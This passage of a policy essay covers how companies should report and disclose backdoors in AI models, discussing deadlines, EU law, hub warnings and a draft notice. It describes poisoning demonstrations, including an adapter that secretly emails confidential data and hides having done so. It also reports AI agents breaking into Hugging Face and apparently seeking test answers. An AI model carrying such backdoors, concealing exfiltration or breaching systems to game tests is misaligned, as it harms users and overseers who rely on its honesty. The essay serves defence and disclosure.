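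The deadline should generally start when the company reproduces a trigger, because it can then show the trigger to the regulator, who can check the claim. The one exception should be when a company has direct evidence that someone tampered with a released model's training, such as altered data and matching login records. It should then report the tampering even if it can't find a trigger. Freund was in roughly this position with xz, since he could see that someone had altered the program but not everything the alteration did.

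A suspected backdoor should start a shorter internal process, giving the company perhaps 30 days to test for the backdoor and record the result. Otherwise, a company could leave its strongest suspicions untested indefinitely.

### From March to the following May

The choice of moment makes a large difference in practice. Suppose an outsider posts poisoned pages in March 2027, and a listed AI company trains a model on them in June. The model then writes insecure code when a trigger appears in its input. The table shows the company's duties under three simplified rules. The company must report within 72 hours of reproducing a trigger, file publicly within four business days of deciding the matter is material, and report within 15 days of learning that someone has been injured.

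| Date | Event | Discovery rule | Materiality rule | Injury rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Outsider posts the pages | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| June 2027 | Company trains the model | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| 15 September 2027 | Company releases it | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| 7 February 2028 | Researcher tells the company about a trigger | Must test the claim | Must start assessing it | No duty |
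| 10 February | Engineers reproduce the trigger | Report due 13 February | Must decide without unreasonable delay | No duty |
| 14 February | Company decides it is material | Already reported | Filing due 18 February | No duty |
| 9 May | Attackers exploit the code at a hospital and a patient is injured | Update the report | May need to update investors | No duty until the company learns of it |
| 23 May | Company learns of the injury | Update the report | May need to update investors | Report due 7 June |

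Customers use the backdoored model for 148 days before the engineers confirm the problem, and none of the rules can shorten that period. The report triggered by discovery arrives 86 days before the first misuse, and the report triggered by injury arrives 29 days after it. The injury report would not have been required if the attackers had only stolen money.

The materiality rule works almost as well here, but only because the company is publicly listed, the model is important to it, and the company accepts that poisoned pages can be an "unauthorized occurrence".

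### Reporting in two steps

Lawmakers could require two reports, a hazard report when a company has credibly discovered a backdoor and an incident report if the backdoor later causes harm. The OECD's definitions already separate hazards from incidents in this way. In the example, the company would file a hazard report by 13 February and an incident report after learning about the patient.

The hazard report could be short, giving the model version, the behaviour, the evidence and what the company is doing about it. It could leave out the trigger. The incident report would use the same reference number and add the victims and the chain of events.

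The strongest objection is that hazard reports would flood regulators. They probably would if suspicion alone were enough to require a report. Suppose developers scan 2,000 models a year, and two of them have backdoors. A scanner that catches 88 percent of backdoors, about Microsoft's rate for fixed replies, and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models would produce about 100 false alarms and, on average, fewer than two real finds. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many released models have backdoors, but false alarms will outnumber real finds whenever backdoors are rare.

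Requiring a reproduced trigger or direct evidence of tampering would remove most false alarms before they reached an official. Limiting the duty to report to behaviour that could plausibly hurt someone would do the same. The frontier laws also cover few companies, so even a broad rule is unlikely to overwhelm the offices that enforce them.

The objection is more serious for a rule covering every published model. *ToxScreen* released all its poisoned models for others to study, and such a rule might require about 800 hazard reports from that one project. The rule would need to exempt models whose makers openly label them as backdoored.

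Companies might also not report a hazard if doing so exposed them to a fine. It would help to keep the reports confidential and to treat companies that reported promptly more leniently if harm followed. Neither measure would make a company look for backdoors, so the two-step rule works best alongside a duty to search for them.

Regulators would also need to decide when to close a hazard report. Withdrawing the affected version should be enough if the company controls every copy. If the company retrains the model instead, it should show that the known trigger and close variations no longer work, because *Sleeper Agents* showed that a model can do well on ordinary safety tests and still have a backdoor.

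## Warning downstream users of a backdoored model

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep, trained an open-weight model to write code that attackers could exploit. She needed ten training examples, about an hour and less than $100, according to Digital Trends. She didn't intend to release the model, but someone else could do the same to a popular model and republish it, as in the tampered copy case. The people who downloaded it would need a warning, which a confidential report to a regulator wouldn't give them.

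### Ten examples and a missing letter

Paxton-Fear first trained a model to adopt a harmless habit, writing JavaScript names in snake_case, with underscores between words. It kept doing so even when she told it to use camelCase. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, an article on a French site for programmers, quotes her as calling this very easy. She then trained in the security flaw, which let attackers run their own commands on a machine using the model's code. SecurityLab, a Russian news site, reports that the flaw also appeared with new prompts and in unfamiliar subject areas. Larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones.

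None of these three reports names the model, gives a success rate or describes a trigger. If the model wrote flawed code all the time, an ordinary security review would probably catch it, so this attack would be easier to detect than the planted backdoor. Paxton-Fear used ten examples, fewer than the 50 to 90 that Souly's team needed to backdoor GPT-3.5, but she controlled the whole training process and presumably didn't have to hide her examples among clean ones.

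In its 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration, Mithril Security showed how an attacker might distribute a tampered model. It altered a copy of GPT-J-6B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. The altered model's accuracy on a standard benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1 percent. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the h. Only EleutherAI could post under the correct name, so the trick depended on people missing the misspelling.

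Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) acknowledges that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. This is only mildly reassuring, because it also argues that nobody can reliably detect such tampering. Without a publicly known case, advice on how to warn users has to come from ordinary software security and from demonstrations, most of them by employees of companies that sell security products.

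### Replacing a hosted model

If a company confirms that a model it released has a backdoor, it can switch customers who use the model over the internet to an earlier version within hours. It also has to contact any cloud providers that run the model on its behalf and any customers who have asked to stay on a fixed version.

The switch doesn't fix what the model has already produced. Insecure code stays in customers' products until someone finds it. If the company has kept records of requests and answers, it can search them for the trigger and contact the customers whose requests contained it. In the previous section's timeline, customers had used the model for 148 days before engineers confirmed the backdoor. A company that deletes its records after 30 days could search only the last fifth of that period, and it would have to warn everyone who used the model earlier.

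### Copies that stay in use

Downloaded weights are much harder to deal with, because the developer can't recall them and has no records of what they did on other people's machines. Daniel Vaughan's *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026) points out that a programmer might get a model from Hugging Face, a company's internal registry or a colleague's checkpoint. Taking down the original affects only programmers who get the model from Hugging Face.

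People also make new models from old ones by fine-tuning them on their own data, merging their weights with another model's, or compressing them to run on cheaper hardware. The new model is a different file, often with a different name, and the backdoor may survive in it.

Some people share only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) trained a malicious adapter on his desktop computer with about 200 examples. The resulting model was an assistant for drug researchers. When it received confidential data about a compound, it emailed the data to an outside address, then answered the researcher's question without mentioning the email. Kaplan used a very small model and a fake email tool, so no data left the machine. He also cites earlier research in which a malicious adapter and a useful one both kept working after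 they were merged. Someone could therefore unknowingly pass on a backdoor in a merged model.

A model that passes backdoor tests can still produce backdoored models when users adapt it. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an attack on image classifiers that activates only if the user has adapted the model with prompt learning, a method that takes little compute, and the image contains a trigger. Before adaptation, the trigger worked 0.10 percent of the time, the same as on a clean model. Afterwards it worked close to 99 percent of the time. Two of the six defences the researchers tried rated every poisoned model as clean.

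BadBone was designed to behave this way, and nobody has shown that it works on language models. Still, a company shouldn't tell users that their adapted models are safe just because the original passed a test. The safest course is to go back to clean weights and repeat the fine-tuning, which usually costs far less than training a model from scratch. This requires that clean weights exist and that the user has kept the fine-tuning data.

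### What model hubs can do

Sites such as Hugging Face can stop further downloads, usually faster than the developer can reach its users. They should disable the files and put a warning in their place rather than delete the whole page, because many people will check that page when their automatic download fails. The JavaScript package registry npm does something similar when it replaces a malicious package with a harmless placeholder.

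Hugging Face also displays family trees that link a model to its fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions. A hub could use such a tree to put a warning on each descendant's page and message its owner. The tree depends largely on uploaders saying which model they started from, so it will miss models from careless or dishonest uploaders. The hub should warn that a descendant *may* have inherited a backdoor, since further training might have removed it.

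People who downloaded the files are harder to contact. Many models can be downloaded without an account. Some developers require an email address first, which gives them a mailing list, but the list won't include anyone who got the files from a colleague. Making everyone register would let developers reach more users but would make downloading somewhat less private and convenient. It seems reasonable to offer voluntary security alerts for every model and to require a contact address only for models that companies are likely to build into important products.

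### Hashes, signatures and component lists

A model file's hash changes if someone alters even a single weight. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes an attack that a hash would expose. The Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos planted a backdoor in a model with 8 billion parameters by altering ten neurons, the simple units that make up a model. To detect such a change, the user needs the correct hash from a trustworthy source, because an impostor can publish the altered file's hash on their own page.

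A digital signature also identifies the issuer. The developer signs the list of hashes with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. PoisonGPT could not have carried a valid signature from EleutherAI. But like a checksum, a signature doesn't expose poisoned training data, because the developer itself signs the model trained on that data.

A software bill of materials lists the components of a product. Once a warning about a backdoored model is out, a company with a good list can find every affected product in minutes instead of asking each of its teams. The list is little help in discovering the backdoor itself. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* warns that backdoors are nearly invisible in such lists.

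| Tool | What it confirms | Tampered copy | Planted backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | The file matches a known one | Exposes the change | Misses it, but later identifies exact copies |
| Signature | Who issued the file, and that nobody has altered it since | Exposes the impostor if users check whose key it is | Misses it, because the company signs the bad model |
| Component list | Which models are in a product | Helps only if the list records the exact file | Misses it, but shows what needs replacing |
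| Training record | Which data and code produced the weights | The altered copy has no matching record | May show who changed the data |

Semgrep wants independent auditors and standards for tracing where models came from. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a blogger's reply, argues that Semgrep worries too much about reading the weights. It says model risk is an integrity problem that calls for verified records of a model's ancestry, reproducible training, and evidence of tampering.

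A user can tell that a model file has changed without understanding every weight. But training records are less useful against an insider whose changes the company approved, because they would list the poisoned dataset as the official one. Reproducing the training wouldn't help either if the second run used the same data. The records would be most useful after the poisoning is discovered, when investigators could use them to find which versions contain the bad examples.

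### What Hugging Face could rule out

In July 2026 Hugging Face had to tell its users whether an intruder had altered any of the models it hosts. OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems during a cybersecurity test, although Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents they were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are small apps that it hosts). It also described the software that the company distributes, its container images and published packages, as "verified clean".

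Hugging Face's statement about its software is stronger than its statement about models and data. It checked the software and found it sound, but for models and data it reported that it had found no sign of changes. The notice doesn't explain how it looked for changes.

A fuller report followed on 27 July. According to Philipp Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents had obtained write permissions and read a store of 136 keys and a small number of source-code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to code, and no unauthorised packages or container images released to users. Dubach rightly warns that this does not prove the agents were unable to change anything.

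The evidence suggests that nobody poisoned a model through this breach. The agents seem to have been looking for test answers, and Hugging Face linked five customer datasets to that search. Anyone who depends on a model could compare its current hash with one recorded before 11 July, when the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. A match would rule out a change to the file during the breach, but not a backdoor that was already in it.

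### Information owed under the AI Act

Few laws require a developer to warn the people who build on its model. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build them into their own AI systems, and to keep that documentation up to date. A known backdoor is surely a limitation, so leaving it out would be hard to defend.

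But Article 53 covers documentation and sets no deadline for urgent warnings. It also exempts models released under a free and open-source licence, unless they pose systemic risk. Providers therefore owe the least to users of smaller open models, who are the hardest to find.

Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a company that finds its high-risk system doesn't comply with the Act must fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it. These duties could work well for a backdoored medical product once Article 20 applies.

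### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network, includes a duty to warn users. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must give an early warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72.

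The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users, and tell them how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer takes too long, the response team can warn users instead. Most of the Act's other requirements start in December 2027, but the reporting rules already cover products sold before then.

A dormant backdoor fits the definition of a severe incident much better than that of an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires reliable evidence that an attacker has used it. An incident is severe if it is *capable* of leading to malicious code in a product or on a user's systems, or of weakening the product's ability to protect important data or functions. The Act's explanatory text gives the example of an attacker inserting malicious code into the security update channel. An insider who plants a backdoor in a coding assistant's model has done something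 very similar, so the manufacturer may have to warn users before anyone is harmed. Neither the state laws nor the AI Act's incident rules usually require a warning that early.

A desktop app with a model inside it is clearly a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, and a backdoor in the model is a problem with that product. Whether the Act covers model weights by themselves is less certain. It defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code", and it doesn't mention weights. A file of weights is a list of numbers that a separate program reads, which sounds more like data than code.

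The best argument for including weights is that the Act covers software components sold separately, and weights determine what a program does much as code does. Many model downloads also include some code. On the wording alone, the argument for excluding bare weights seems slightly better, but excluding them would have the odd result that a company that builds a model into an app must warn its customers, while the model's developer has no duty to warn the company.

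The Act generally leaves online services, including hosted models, to NIS2, but it covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work. It would therefore probably cover a model that a company hosts to run its own phone app, but not a chatbot that people can use only through a website.

The Act also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who shares a fine-tuned model for free has no duty to report. A company that gives away software to sell other services may be acting commercially. Some models described as open could also fall outside the exemption because their licences restrict how people can use them. Foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and don't face fines. A hub doesn't become responsible as a seller just by hosting other people's files.

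### Advisories and contracts

Where no statute applies, a developer can still publish a security advisory. Many companies use tools that read advisories and automatically flag affected software, but these tools need a precise identifier. It is unsettled whether a backdoored model can get a CVE number. Either way, the advisory should list the model's full name on each hub, the affected versions and the hashes of their files.

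Contracts can create a duty to warn, but many are written with stolen data in mind. A clause that covers "unauthorised access to customer data" wouldn't apply to a planted backdoor until someone used the backdoor to steal that data. A customer that builds on a hosted model could instead ask the developer to give notice within 72 hours of reproducing a trigger or finding direct evidence that someone tampered with the released version. The contract should also require the developer to help identify affected outputs.

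People who download open weights usually have no such bargaining power. Common licences, including MIT and Apache 2.0, provide the files "as is". In the United States, some courts recognise a seller's duty to warn about dangers discovered after a sale. Under the American Law Institute's widely cited summary of this rule, the duty depends on whether the seller can identify the users and reach them effectively, and whether the risk is serious enough to justify the effort. An open-weight developer could argue that it sold nothing and does not know who its users are. But posting a notice on the model's page takes almost no effort, so these are poor reasons for giving no warning.

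### Whether to publish the trigger

Users who know the trigger can test their copies of the model, search their records for the trigger, and check any models they have made from the original. But publishing the trigger also helps attackers, and how much depends on who sets off the backdoor.

In Kaplan's model, researchers set off the backdoor by doing their jobs, and the stolen data went to an address the attacker had already chosen. In Papailiopoulos's model, an ordinary "connection refused" error made an AI agent download and run a program. Keeping these triggers secret would protect hardly anyone, because the original attacker doesn't have to do anything further and a second attacker would gain little by learning them. The company should publish the triggers at once, along with the email or web address involved, so users can block the address and search their records for it.

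Warning users is more difficult when attackers have to supply a secret phrase to trigger the backdoor. Someone who learns the phrase could put it in a file that a coding agent will read, and the agent might then write insecure code for its owner. Withholding the phrase from the warning gives users time to replace the model.

Leaving the trigger phrase out of a public warning may not give downstream users much time, because attackers could look for the phrase with a scanner like Microsoft's. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team, told The Register that his group could work out the trigger if someone told it that a model had a backdoor, as quoted in Briefly's *Three clues your LLM may be poisoned*. Automated searches did poorly in *ToxScreen*, which suggests that his claim is too confident. Still, skilled attackers would learn from the warning which model to examine, and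 if its weights are open, they can examine it for as long as they like.

A company might try publishing only a hash of the trigger, so that users could compare it with hashes of phrases in their records. This would keep a long random string secret, but not a few ordinary words. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities. A computer that tests a billion hashes a second would try them all in about 17 minutes.

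If the model exists only on the company's own machines, the company should replace it and then publish the trigger so that customers can check their past work. Copies of an open model will never all disappear, so the company can't wait for that before publishing. It could give the trigger privately to model hubs, companies that host the model and the largest known users, then publish it about a week later. This favours large users over small ones, and someone on the list may leak the trigger. But the companies that host the model for thousands of others would have a chance to withdraw it before attackers knew how to exploit it.

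### A draft notice

Suppose the company in the previous section's timeline had also published its model's weights. Its engineers reproduce the trigger on 10 February 2028. The company could publish this notice the next day:

> **Security notice, 11 February 2028: Stop using Coder 7.0, 7.1 and 7.2, which contain a backdoor.** Example AI has confirmed that these versions write insecure code when a certain phrase appears in a user's request or in a file or web page the model reads. Version 6.4 was trained on different data and does not respond to the phrase. Hashes of the affected files are attached. Fine-tuned, merged and compressed models made from these versions may have the same backdoor, even if they pass ordinary tests. Switch to version 6.4 and rebuild any derived models from its weights. Review code the affected versions have written since 15 September 2027, starting with code that passes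 user input to system commands. Keep your records, because you may need them to find out whether anyone used the backdoor. Example AI does not yet know who planted the backdoor or whether anyone has exploited it. It will publish the phrase on 18 February, but hosting companies that need it sooner can contact the security team. The next update will be on 14 February.

Users need to know the start date because replacing the model doesn't fix five months of existing code. They also need to know that the phrase can arrive in a file, or they may assume they are safe because only trusted employees type requests. The company doesn't offer a cleaned version of 7.2 because it can't retrain the model in a day and hasn't shown that a quick fix would remove the backdoor.

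Some of the notice will probably turn out to be wrong. Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the intrusion had lasted and its description of the datasets. Dubach prefers dated corrections to silent changes. Example AI should publish dated corrections too, especially if it finds that version 6.4 is also affected, because users who followed its first instructions would have to switch versions again.
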